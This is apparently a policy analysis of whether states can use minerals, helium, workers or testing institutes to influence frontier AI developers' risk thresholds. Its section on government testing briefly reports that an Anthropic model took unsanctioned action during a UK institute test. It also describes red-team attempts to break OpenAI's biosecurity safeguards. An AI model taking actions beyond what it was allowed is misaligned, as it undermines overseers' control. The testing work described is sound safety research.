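China has kept its ability to threaten export controls by suspending them for short periods at a time. In November 2026 it extended the suspension of its new rare earth controls only until 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The suspension of the gallium and germanium ban now runs until 27 January, but American military users still cannot buy either metal, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

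The ban raised prices more than it stopped supplies. Between January and October 2025 the European price of germanium metal rose by 71 percent. American imports of the metal fell by two-thirds, but extra imports of germanium dioxide made up part of the loss. American imports of gallium metal more than doubled.

Kumar (2026) concludes in *Lessons from China's Weaponisation of Critical Minerals* that the United States was remarkably resilient because it turned to suppliers in Japan, Germany and Canada. That may be too optimistic for gallium, because primary producers outside China together made only about 9,000 kg in 2025, while the United States imported 25,000 kg. Much of the difference was probably recycled metal, old stock or Chinese gallium shipped through other countries, and China might be able to block those shipments.

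The ban also cost China very little, since American imports of gallium metal from all countries were worth only about $15 million in 2025. The Netherlands, by contrast, would risk billions of euros of ASML's sales every quarter if it halted the company's exports. China can also withstand American retaliation better than the Netherlands can, so it comes much closer to meeting Dylan's three conditions for leverage. A middle power with the same minerals would probably win less than China did. Even China bargained over tariffs and export controls, rather than over how American companies judge the danger of their models.

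### Congo's cobalt and Indonesia's nickel

Congo suspended cobalt exports in February 2025 because a glut had driven down the price. In October it replaced the ban with quotas of up to 96,600 tonnes a year for 2026 and 2027, about 42 percent of what it mined in 2025.

The price of cobalt hydroxide, the partly processed form in which Congo exports most of its cobalt, rose more than 300 percent during 2025, according to the Cobalt Institute's *Cobalt Market Report 2025* (2026). If Congo could sell 42 percent of its output at four times the old price, it would earn about 1.7 times as much as it would from selling everything at the old price.

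It has been slow to collect that money. Large-scale exports had not resumed by February 2026, according to SMM's *U.S. Launches "Project Vault", Adding Uncertainty to Cobalt Supply from DRC* (2026). The Cobalt Institute's *Biannual Cobalt Market report H1 2026* (2026) reports that prices softened as demand weakened, and forecasts that world mine output will fall by about 16 percent in 2026 as Congolese miners cut production.

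Indonesia restricted nickel exports more to attract factories than to raise the price. It banned exports of unprocessed ore in 2014, relaxed the ban in 2017 and restored it in 2020, so that companies would have to process the ore in Indonesia. Chinese companies built most of the new smelters. Indonesia's share of the world's mined nickel rose from about a third in 2019 to about 60 percent in 2024. The EU won a WTO case against the ban in 2022, but Indonesia kept the ban and appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which cannot hear the case because it has no judges.

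Indonesia's new smelters produced so much nickel that the price fell sharply in 2023, and the Australian company BHP suspended its nickel business the following year. Indonesia gained industry and market share at competitors' expense, but it depended heavily on Chinese investors to do so.

Indonesia's nickel industry also weakens Congo's position, because its nickel ore contains cobalt. Indonesia mined 44,000 tonnes of cobalt in 2025, up from 35,000 the year before, and the Cobalt Institute expects it to add more new supply than Congo over the next five years. Congo has hardly any capacity to make refined cobalt metal. Battery makers can also switch to batteries based on iron and phosphorus, which need neither cobalt nor nickel and already have a large share of the Chinese market.

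Neither metal gives its producer much leverage over AI developers. Congo's restrictions mainly affect Chinese refineries and the battery industry. About half of the cobalt used in the United States goes into heat-resistant alloys, mostly for jet engines, and data centres can use backup batteries that contain no cobalt.

### Helium after the attacks on Qatar

Helium looked like a much more direct threat, because nearly half the machines in a chip factory use it and almost nothing affordable can replace it. In 2025 Taiwan bought nearly 88 percent of its imported rare gases from Qatar, according to *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat to chipmaking* puts South Korea's dependence on Qatari helium at 64.7 percent.

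Early in the 2026 war, Iranian attacks shut Qatar's main gas complex and Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz. About a third of the world's helium supply disappeared from the market. In late March, a manager at VAT, a Swiss maker of chip-equipment components, said the shortage was already affecting production there and at other companies, according to *Helium shortage has started impacting tech supply chains, execs say* (Baptista, 2026).

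The large chipmakers nevertheless kept running. Petroni and Orru reported in June, in *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers*, that these companies had long-term contracts and several suppliers, and that gas companies could draw on helium stored in underground caverns. Chipmakers could also outbid most other users.

The quantities help explain why that was enough. The world produced 190 million cubic metres of helium in 2025, so losing all of Qatar's 63 million would leave 127 million. Chipmakers use about a quarter of the total, or roughly 48 million, and could get all they needed if other customers absorbed the shortfall.

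Recycling further reduced the need for new helium. TechInsights' *The Iran War's Helium disconnect update* reports that TSMC recovers 80 to 90 percent of the helium it uses. By July the United States had become the leading source of helium and similar gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026).

The shortage continued into the autumn. In October the Chinese news service Cailian Press (2026) reported that spot prices had tripled since the war began and that Qatar had resumed only part of its production. In November, Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) quoted a chemistry professor who had not heard of any plant shutdowns, but also reported that one of the three suppliers to Polar, an American chipmaker, was rationing deliveries.

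An attack cut off Qatar's exports, and Qatar asked for nothing in return for restoring them, so the episode is evidence only of how much harm a cut-off would do. Chipmakers adapted within months to losing a third of the world's helium supply. This suggests that Qatar could not expect to gain much from a deliberate embargo, particularly since it relies on American forces for protection.

The United States gained the most influence, because it is the largest helium producer and now supplies the Asian chipmakers that used to rely on Qatar. Other producers kept more of their helium for themselves. Russia introduced export controls in April (St. John, 2026, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*), and China temporarily banned exports in July (Hsiao, 2026, *China's temporary helium export ban*).

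Natural gas gives exporters similarly indirect leverage. The United States is the world's largest gas producer, so a foreign supplier could not cut power to American data centres by withholding gas. Withholding it could hurt Taiwan and South Korea, which import nearly all of their gas, but neither government sets an American developer's risk thresholds.

### Months of stock and years of construction

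Buyers can use up their stocks long before anyone opens a new mine or refinery. American industry held 3,400 kg of gallium at the end of 2025 and used 19,000 kg that year, so its stock would last

3,400 ÷ 19,000 × 12 ≈ 2.1 months.

If a new refinery takes three years to build, a stock worth 2.1 months of normal use could replace only about 6 percent of normal use over that period. The three-year figure is an assumption, but S&P Global's *QatarEnergy expects 3-5 years to repair LNG facilities after strikes* (2026) suggests that even repairs to a large gas plant can take that long.

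| Stock | Months of normal use | Share of use it could replace for three years |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium, American users | 2.1 | 6% |
| Cobalt, American industry | 1.9 | 5% |
| Helium at chip factories, lower estimate | 1.4 | 4% |
| Helium at Samsung and SK Hynix, higher estimate | 4 to 6 | 11–17% |
| Helium in caverns, if reserved for chipmakers | More than 12 | More than 33% |

A consultant quoted by Tom's Hardware gave the lower helium estimate, and suppliers quoted by Firstpost gave the higher one. A new mine often takes more than ten years to open. Spread over that time, each of the first three stocks would cover less than 2 percent of use. Buyers therefore have to find other suppliers, recycle more or use less.

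This gap gives a dominant supplier its best opportunity to bargain, but AI developers would feel the effect of an embargo only after chipmakers had used up their stocks and finished the chips already in their factories. A halt in ASML's deliveries would involve a similar delay. An embargo announced a month before a dangerous model's release would do almost nothing to delay it.

A long embargo would also make it more profitable for competitors to build new capacity. Companies have announced new gallium projects in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan and South Korea. In February 2026 the United States launched Project Vault, a stockpile of critical minerals. In 2025 the country had sought offers for 7,480 tonnes of cobalt, enough for about nine months at that year's rate of use, but cancelled the purchase. Stocks on that scale would make a short embargo much less of a threat.

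### What Pax Silica asks of its members

Washington has tried to protect its supplies through Pax Silica, a grouping it leads. The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed the founding declaration in December 2025. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined soon afterwards, according to the Hudson Institute (2026). The Netherlands joined in June 2026.

Pax Silica members agree to coordinate on economic security, expand production in trusted countries and encourage investment in one another's supply chains, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). The declaration is non-binding. ORF America's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* describes a hub-and-spoke arrangement in which Washington also signs separate agreements and can draw on each partner's strengths. This suits the United States better than a club whose suppliers bargain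 with it collectively.

The grouping still depends on minerals from countries outside it. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* argues that Australia and India alone cannot meet its needs, and recommends helping producing countries process their own minerals. A country like Congo could plausibly demand a refinery as a condition of joining, since its potential partners already have reason to pay for one.

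### Whether minerals have bought a say in AI safety

No mineral producer is publicly known to have asked for a say in a developer's risk thresholds. Congo sought a better price, Indonesia sought factories, and China sought relief from American trade measures. The opening of the *Pax Silica Declaration* calls "trustworthy systems" essential to security and prosperity, but it sets no standard for what makes an AI system trustworthy.

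China's suspended October 2025 rules came closest to linking minerals with the use of AI. Officials would have reviewed each application to export rare earths for advanced chips or for research on AI with potential military uses. The rules would have controlled who could build such systems without requiring anyone to make them safer.

A producer could in principle use licences the same way, by refusing to supply gallium for chips destined for a developer with lax risk thresholds. But the metal passes through wafer makers, chipmakers, server manufacturers and cloud companies before a developer uses it, and each might serve hundreds of other customers. The producer would struggle to trace its gallium, and would have to cut off the whole industry to be sure of reaching one company.

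It would have a better chance of getting something the other side would concede more readily, such as guaranteed access to American models or subsidised computing. Governments already exchange minerals for investment, so adding computing to those deals would be a fairly small step.

The mineral and helium measures up to December 2026 moved none of the five objects of bargaining.

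## AI researchers and data workers

A country with no machines or minerals to withhold may still have workers AI developers need. Researchers usually move to the country where a developer is based. Data workers stay at home, in countries such as Kenya, India and the Philippines, and label, rate or filter developers' training data. Governments can rarely stop researchers from leaving, and developers can usually replace data workers.

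### Where researchers come from and where they go

Several studies of researchers with papers at NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, use the country of their first degree as a rough guide to their origin. In 2019, 29 percent had studied in China but only 11 percent worked there, while 59 percent worked in the United States, according to Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* By 2025, half had started out in China and about 37 percent of top researchers worked there, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, which cites figures from The Economist.

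IFP's *Immigrant founders are making the United States the global leader in AI* (2025) found that 25 of the 42 American companies on a Forbes list of leading AI startups, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had at least one immigrant founder.

A government would have to bring its researchers home from abroad before it could use them as leverage. Sheehan and Zhuang traced 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions and ten had moved to Chinese ones. Suppose a developer employs 1,000 researchers, 110 of them from India, matching India's 11 percent share of researchers at American institutions in 2019. If India called them home and they returned at the same rate as the Chinese researchers, the developer would lose 11 people in six years, or about two a year.

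A state has more power over researchers who have not yet left. China reportedly restricted foreign travel by some AI company staff in 2025. But international human rights law protects the right to leave one's country, and a government that stopped its researchers from leaving might have no comparable work to offer them. China has kept more of its graduates mainly by giving them reasons to stay. Nearly 70 percent of those who earned a first degree there were still in the country in 2025, compared with 37 percent in 2019.

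Researchers who return home can also weaken a developer's commitment to its thresholds by strengthening its competitors. Yang Zhilin, one of the ten who returned to China, founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. Anthropic and OpenAI have both made some of their safety commitments conditional on what competitors do, so a stronger rival gives them more reason to loosen those commitments.

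### What visas and recruitment have changed

American visa policy has probably kept more researchers out of the United States than any foreign government could recall. Chinese students and researchers have faced long visa delays since 2018. Some are now afraid to travel in case they are refused re-entry, according to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025). In September 2025, the Trump administration added a $100,000 fee for many new skilled-worker visas, which Time warned could further hurt innovation.

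Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had fallen 89 percent since 2017, and 80 percent in the last year. The fee came too late in 2025 to explain most of the decline. Arrivals still exceeded departures by an average of 26 in 2025. This appears to be a monthly figure, which would make the net gain about 310 people for the year, in a country with 220,520 AI authors and inventors. The data leave out people working in China and include many who have never worked on a frontier model.

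American developers kept releasing stronger models anyway, and none is known to have changed a threshold because it could not hire enough foreigners. They already had most of the people they needed, and recruits who could not get a US visa could often work for the same company in London or Zurich.

Britain and Canada have tried to attract some of these researchers. The British government announced a £54 million fund in June 2025, and Canada budgeted up to C$1.7 billion that November to recruit more than 1,000 researchers. Stanford HAI's averages for 2025 show a net gain of 5.2 for Britain and a net loss of 7.1 for Canada, though Canada's programme was too new to have affected them. Successful recruitment could help either country staff a government testing institute or, eventually, build a domestic rival to American developers. It would not give either government a say in those developers'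 decisions, and in Britain some of the recruits would probably join Google DeepMind.

### How developers hire data workers

A developer rarely employs data workers itself. It hires an outsourcing company or an online work platform, which recruits people on short contracts or pays them by the task. The developer can drop the supplier without dismissing anyone, and can argue in court that the workers were never its employees.

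OpenAI's work with Sama, an outsourcing company based in San Francisco with a large office in Nairobi, shows how little money data labelling can involve. From late 2021, Sama's Kenyan staff labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse to train an OpenAI filter to detect such text. Windows Central's *The human cost behind ChatGPT is worse than you think*, which draws on an investigation by Time, reports that the contracts were worth $200,000 and that OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour. The workers received between $1.32 and $2 an hour, according to Quartz. At $12.50 an hour, $200,000 would buy 16,000 hours of work, or about eight people working full-time for a year.

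Sama cancelled all its work for OpenAI in February 2022, eight months early, because the material was distressing. Losing the supplier did not stop OpenAI from releasing ChatGPT that November, though Sama's staff may already have finished the most useful labelling.

### The lawsuits against Meta

The main legal fight in Kenya concerns Facebook, whose owner, Meta, also develops AI models. Sama moderated Facebook posts from Nairobi. In May 2022 a former moderator, Daniel Motaung, sued Sama and Meta, alleging human trafficking, poor mental health support and union busting. Sama stopped moderating in early 2023, and Meta moved the work to Luxembourg-based Majorel. More than 180 moderators then sued. They said they had lost their jobs for trying to organise a union and that Majorel had blacklisted them, The Eastleigh Voice reported.

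In May 2023, more than 150 moderators in Nairobi voted to form a union. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) describes people who had moderated content for Meta, TikTok and ChatGPT demanding that the companies face up to the harm the work had done.

Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it because it was not registered in Kenya and did not employ the moderators, but the courts disagreed. Nothias writes in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* that one judge held that Meta was the moderators' "true employer", partly because they used its software. In September 2024, the Court of Appeal let both cases continue.

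The moderators have won much less on the substance of their claims. In June 2023 the labour court ordered Sama to keep paying them and Meta to provide psychological care. Mediation then failed, and the moderators' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, accused the companies of stalling. In December the court refused to hold Meta in contempt. In April 2026 it ordered a Meta director to face cross-examination, according to Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026). By then, almost four years after Motaung sued, no judge had ruled on his allegations.

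### What the companies and the government did next

Meta's moderation work later moved to Ghana, according to *Kenya*, an analysis by SOMO, a Dutch group that studies multinational companies. Other firms left Kenya more abruptly, including the American company Scale AI, which closed its data-work platform Remotasks to workers there in March 2024.

Sama continued to label data for Meta until April 2026, when Meta ended that contract too and Sama announced 1,108 redundancies (Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026)). Less than two months earlier, workers had told Swedish newspapers that they had seen people having sex and using the toilet in footage from Meta's smart glasses. The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract* reports that workers got six days' notice. A Kenyan workers' organisation said Meta ended the contract in retaliation. Meta said Sama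 did not meet its standards, which Sama denied, according to SigmaLive's *Meta layoffs after smart glasses explicit footage claims*. The timing fits the workers' explanation but does not prove it. Kenya's data protection regulator had confirmed an investigation into the glasses two weeks before the redundancies, according to HapaKenya (2026).

Kenya's government mostly tried to keep the jobs. Atieno, Chukunzira and Saba report in *Inside Kenya’s Hidden Deals with Big Tech* (2026) that Sama took its legal troubles to President William Ruto. In December 2024 Ruto said publicly that Sama had been about to move most of its operations to Uganda, and assured the company that "nobody will take you to court again on any matter".

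He was referring to a bill that would make the outsourcing company liable for any claim by its employees, so workers could sue Sama but not Meta. The Senate majority leader, who drafted it, said the industry had asked for it. Meta denied having lobbied for the bill, and SOMO suggests it may not have needed to, because the risk of losing the jobs was obvious. The Standard's *Ruto's push to protect Big Tech sparks constitutional showdown* reports that opponents challenged the bill in court. A 2025 bill would help claimants in one respect, by confirming that people can sue foreign companies not registered in Kenya, according to the Kenyan newspaper The Star (2025).

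A threat by Kenya to ban data work would therefore fail the bargaining test, because no company would believe a president who was promising to protect its supplier.

### Why developers can replace data workers

Even a credible ban would cost a developer little. If the developer needed 1,108 workers, as many as Sama laid off, and paid each $12.50 an hour for 2,000 hours a year, it would spend about $28 million a year. Paying three times as much in another country would add about $55 million, or roughly 0.1 percent of the $50 billion that OpenAI committed to computing for 2026.

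These sums also mean a developer could easily afford counselling or higher pay. A country could reasonably ask for both, but it might lose the work to a neighbour that didn't.

Developers also need less of this labour for some tasks than they once did:

| Work | Possible replacement | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting abusive text | A filter trained on earlier labels | New slang and less common languages |
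| Rating answers for harm | An AI model that applies written principles | It may repeat its own mistakes |
| Judging specialist answers | Doctors, lawyers or programmers on contract | Much higher pay |
| Producing training examples | Synthetic data, meaning data that AI generates | Weak evidence for the largest models |

In December 2022, Anthropic published a method that replaced human ratings of harm with a model that criticised and ranked answers according to a short list of principles. People still rated how helpful the answers were.

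Stanford HAI found no definitive evidence that synthetic data can fully replace real data in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. Mixing the two can make that stage five to ten times faster, but does not produce a better model than real data alone. These limits give data workers little extra leverage, because most pre-training text comes from websites and books, not from hired writers. Meta's use of Sama until 2026 shows that companies still want human labels for some material, but they can buy those labels in many countries.

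### Whether researchers could become replaceable too

AI systems may eventually replace some researchers as well. The three leading American developers all have a threshold for AI that automates research, so they evidently take the possibility seriously. A developer whose models could plan and run routine experiments would need fewer people for that work and would lose less if some of them left.

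Researchers could lose most of their leverage when they have the most reason to use it. If Anthropic's models crossed the company's risk threshold by becoming able to replace its research staff, the employees best placed to object to a dangerous decision could no longer stop the work by refusing to do it.

### When workers have had more influence

Researchers have forced large changes from inside companies. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons, though it dropped that promise in 2025. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft after the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

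OpenAI's staff showed that researchers acting together can change who runs a frontier developer, and therefore who approves its risk thresholds. But they were not asking for stricter thresholds, and many owned shares that a long delay could make less valuable. A researcher who objects alone usually just changes employer. The Star reported that Yao Shunyu left Anthropic in 2025 for Google, another frontier developer, partly because he disagreed with Anthropic executives' statements about China.

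A foreign government might gain more from what researchers know. Since November 2025 the European Commission has run a confidential channel for developers' staff to report breaches of the AI Act. An employee could tell the AI Office that a company had ignored its own threshold. Officials would struggle to discover this from the company's documents.

Kenya's courts provide the best counterexample for data workers. In a third case, two Ethiopians and a Kenyan human rights group accuse Facebook of spreading hatred during Ethiopia's civil war. They want the company to stop promoting hateful posts, hire enough moderators who understand local languages, and create a $1.6 billion fund for victims. *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) explains that the High Court accepted the case because Facebook had a moderation centre in Nairobi when they filed it,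 and that moving the work away later did not free Meta from the lawsuit.

The labour court's first ruling in Motaung's case could apply even more widely, because it also relied on Meta's advertising revenue in Kenya. A similar argument might work against an AI developer that sold subscriptions in Kenya but had no workers there. A judge could perhaps order the developer to pay damages or change how its model behaved in Kenya. Changing a worldwide risk threshold would be much harder, and the company could respond to an expensive judgment by leaving the Kenyan market.

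Kenya has also had some success where a company could not move the work. After drivers went on strike, the government capped the commission that ride-hailing companies could charge at 18 percent. Uber had been taking 25 percent and fought the cap in court, but it could not replace its Nairobi drivers with drivers in Ghana. Uber eventually said it would comply, although a drivers' union claims that it still charges more than the cap.

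By December 2026, no state had used researchers or data workers to change any of the five objects of bargaining, including the level of a risk threshold. Google employees had changed deployment terms for one military customer, without help from a foreign government.

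## Government testing institutes and their access to models

Governments can also hire AI researchers and offer to test developers' models. Britain has done this most extensively. Its AI Security Institute, set up in 2023, has more than 100 technical staff, including some from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The EU's evaluation unit has far fewer. Developers have let the British institute test models before release and have improved their safeguards with its help, but the institute has no legal right to access models.

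### What the access agreements promise

Schwab and colleagues point out that the institute has no statutory mandate and tests only what companies choose to submit. Britain has instead signed memoranda of understanding with developers, which record what both sides intend to do but bind neither.

Under the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), Google DeepMind will give the institute "priority technical access" to its frontier models for three years. It will also share information on signs that AI progress is accelerating, on economic effects and on new security risks. The memorandum sets no minimum time for testing before a release and does not require DeepMind to act on what the testers find.

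Britain and Google also agreed that taking part would neither help nor harm Google's chances of winning government contracts. Britain thereby gave up possible leverage, since it could have required companies to give its testers access before selling AI to the state. Japan does attach testing conditions to government sales. Schwab and colleagues describe a 2026 guideline under which suppliers of generative AI to the Japanese government must meet testing requirements, and officials check a system again after a major model update.

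OpenAI promised less in the *Memorandum of understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities*, which says only that its cooperation with the UK government "may include" expanding its existing work with the AI Security Institute. Anthropic said in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that it had given British and American government testers access to its systems at various stages of development. The institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* reports that both companies also supplied non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

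### What developers do with the findings

The institute's researchers report weaknesses to the developer, which decides whether to fix them and when to release the model. The institute publishes some of its results, such as an April 2026 evaluation of how Anthropic's Mythos model performed in simulated cyberattacks. But outsiders cannot always tell which models it has tested. In January 2026 a member of parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute early access to their latest models, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government did not give a running commentary on testing, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A developer that ignored a finding might therefore escape public criticism.

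There is good evidence that the institute's work has led developers to add safeguards. In May 2025 it began continuous attempts, not tied to any one launch, to break OpenAI's protections against biological misuse, including those in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. CyberScoop reported that British and American government researchers had found many previously unknown vulnerabilities and ways to attack OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and that OpenAI improved its safeguards as a result. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic also changed its defences in response to the institute's findings. After an Anthropic model took unsanctioned action during one of the institute's tests in July 2026, the company published its own assessment of the model's conduct.

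The evidence on delayed releases is much weaker. The institute tested OpenAI's Astra before its public release, in about the first week of September 2026, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. But OpenAI already had its own evidence about Astra and the breach of Hugging Face as reasons to slow down. The institute may have influenced how OpenAI released Astra without causing any delay.

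Connecting the institute to a revised threshold is even harder. Google DeepMind credited its own research when it added a threshold for manipulation, and Anthropic cited competition when it loosened its commitments to delay. Private advice from an institute could have contributed to either change, but outsiders would struggle to detect its influence.

### The international network and Kenya's place in it

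Ten members formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. They are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States, according to the AI Security Institute (2026). The members later renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK government took over as coordinator.

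Much of the network's work is on how to test. In October and November 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers ran Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model that anyone could already download, on three public tests covering school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in several languages. According to NIST, the American standards agency, the teams recorded settings such as the randomness allowed in the model's answers and their maximum length. They also used two software platforms so that they could discuss how differences in method affected the results.

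Singapore, Japan and Britain then led a larger exercise on how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and Australia also took part, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) explains that the organisers wanted to know whether test results change with the language. If they do, a model that looks safe in English might be less safe for people in Kenya who use it in Swahili.

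Both exercises were valuable mainly for helping governments agree on methods, and neither was designed to decide whether a developer could release a model. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* later announced the members' list of agreed practices and open questions on automated testing. In July 2026 the network's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* added advice for independent evaluators.

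Kenya is the network's only African member and the only one that is not a high-income economy. At the launch, its representative, Ambassador Thigo, said the network would help countries share knowledge and avoid fragmented rules, according to KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*. Membership lets Kenya help develop test methods but does not give it access to unreleased models. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (June 2026) reported that the American government and the British institute had access to Mythos and that Anthropic had offered the EU access after talks, while most governments had no access. Chatham House also observed that the network was not designed for political action.

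A state without access to models could try to get findings from a state that has it. Britain and Australia agreed in May 2026 to share information on frontier capabilities and their research results, according to the UK government's *UK and Australia agree deeper ties to tackle AI risks*. Kenya could ask for similar terms, though a developer might object if Britain passed on confidential results.

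Kenya could also offer records of AI incidents in return. Schwab and colleagues cite Iradukunda's proposal that countries record serious AI incidents under the harm categories in the EU's Code of Practice and share the records with the AI Office, which can demand information from developers. Iradukunda warns that the better-resourced partner in such an arrangement would set the agenda and the methods. Kenya has promised a channel for reporting incidents but has not yet set one up.

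### How little of the law reaches developers

Few governments outside the network's richest members could force a developer to cooperate with a test. Schwab and colleagues searched the laws, official guidance, strategies and bills of twenty jurisdictions between 8 June and 30 July 2026. They found 101 relevant documents with 382 provisions on assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting and monitoring dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents. They also recorded 205 cases in which a completed search found nothing.

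The researchers used an AI model to help extract about 80 percent of these records, then checked those records against the original texts. Outside experts reviewed the results for every jurisdiction. The study leaves out defence and national security, so it may miss some of the powers governments would use in an emergency. The percentages don't describe middle powers in general, because the researchers chose the jurisdictions for variety.

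Of the 85 provisions in binding law, the EU had 26 and Brazil 18, while ten jurisdictions had none. Non-binding rules can still have some force. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance as an order.

Sixteen jurisdictions had 136 provisions on evaluation between them, but only six of the provisions were binding. Ninety allowed or required organisations to assess themselves, 30 provided for an independent evaluator, and some did both.

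South Korea may be an exception to Schwab and colleagues' conclusion that only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. They list Article 30 of South Korea's 2025 AI law among the binding evaluation provisions that apply to the company that built the model.

Eleven jurisdictions had a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office could act on its findings. The institutes in Britain, Canada, Japan, India and elsewhere can assess risks and give advice, but they cannot order a developer to change a model.

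Some of the strictest proposals come from developing states:

| State | What its main AI bill would do | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Make developers assess risks, accredit auditors and create a commissioner with enforcement powers | In committee, with no binding rules on general-purpose AI in force |
| Nigeria | Require risk assessments and accredit auditors | In committee, with nothing in force |
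| Brazil | Require risk assessments and reports of serious incidents | In committee after more than three years |
| Chile | Require developers and companies that use AI to evaluate it | Before the legislature since 2024 |

Brazil's 18 binding provisions come from separate rules on crime, courts and elections. One requires courts to audit their own use of AI, and another covers people who distribute AI-generated campaign material, but neither applies to the developer of the underlying model. In Chile, two experts expected the bill to go no further in its present form, partly because the government that took office in March 2026 had not supported it.

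Schwab and colleagues raise the possibility that countries with smaller AI industries regulate more ambitiously, but leave the question open. None of the four bills has yet cost a developer anything. If Kenya passed its bill, it would still need to enforce the law against foreign companies, although its courts' rulings against Meta might help.

### How a change of test can move a model across a threshold

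An institute without legal powers might still influence thresholds through its expertise in measuring dangerous capabilities, because the choice of measurement can matter as much as the wording of the threshold. For example, OpenAI defines its High threshold for biology as the ability to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. The definition leaves open which novices, which tasks and how much help would count.

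Schwab and colleagues found that most official rules on safety testing name a type of test but don't say what result would count as a failure. Only two provisions, one in the EU's Code of Practice and one in the British institute's published approach, mention human uplift testing, which measures how much a model adds to what people could already do. An institute that designs a convincing test therefore faces few competing standards from legislators.

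Suppose a developer uses 100 biology tasks and requires stronger safeguards once a model solves 60 of them. These numbers are invented. The model always solves 40 tasks, never solves another 30, and has a 50 percent chance of solving each of the remaining 30 on any attempt. If the testers allow *n* independent attempts at each task and count it as solved when at least one attempt succeeds, the expected score is

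40 + 30 × (1 − 0.5^*n*).

| Attempts allowed | Expected score | Has the model reached 60? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | No |
| 2 | 62.5 | Yes |
| 3 | 66.25 | Yes |

If an institute persuaded the developer to allow two attempts, the developer would have to add its safeguards even though neither the model nor the threshold had changed. For this model, the new test would have the same effect as keeping a single attempt and lowering the threshold to 55.

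The developer could reasonably disagree about which test is better. A hacker can often see at once whether an attack has worked, so allowing several attempts is realistic in a test of hacking. A novice trying to make a pathogen might not recognise the right answer among three, which is an argument for counting only one answer. Better measurement could also help a developer that wants to relax its safeguards, for instance if an institute showed that a model with a high score on written questions gave novices little help in a laboratory.

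The choice of test matters less if a developer is cautious. With the 10-point safety margin from the earlier example of a biological tier, the developer would act at 50, and the model would trigger the safeguards under all three rules. OpenAI was similarly cautious when it applied the safeguards for its High threshold to the reasoning version of GPT-5 without definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold.

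### When a developer withdraws access

Testing gives an institute influence only while developers are willing to listen, and they can stop sharing their models at any time. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to a group of approved partners without first giving it to the British institute. ITPro reported that this was the first time the institute had missed Anthropic's pre-release testing. Anthropic did not publicly explain the decision. British officials worried that American developers were becoming more protectionist.

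On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, an American official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. So even a developer that wants British testers to see its model might withhold it to please its home government.

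Washington dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph report summarised in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). Narayan, who had lobbied for the change, credited a recent summit with King Charles for bringing ministers and technology executives together. He was "very confident" that Britain could test the latest models. But he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026).

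Britain could not have gained much by threatening to stop testing. The US government's testing body has agreements with five developers and has carried out more than 40 evaluations, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Developers also give it versions of their models with weaker safeguards. If the British institute stopped work, developers would lose some British expertise but could still turn to the American body.

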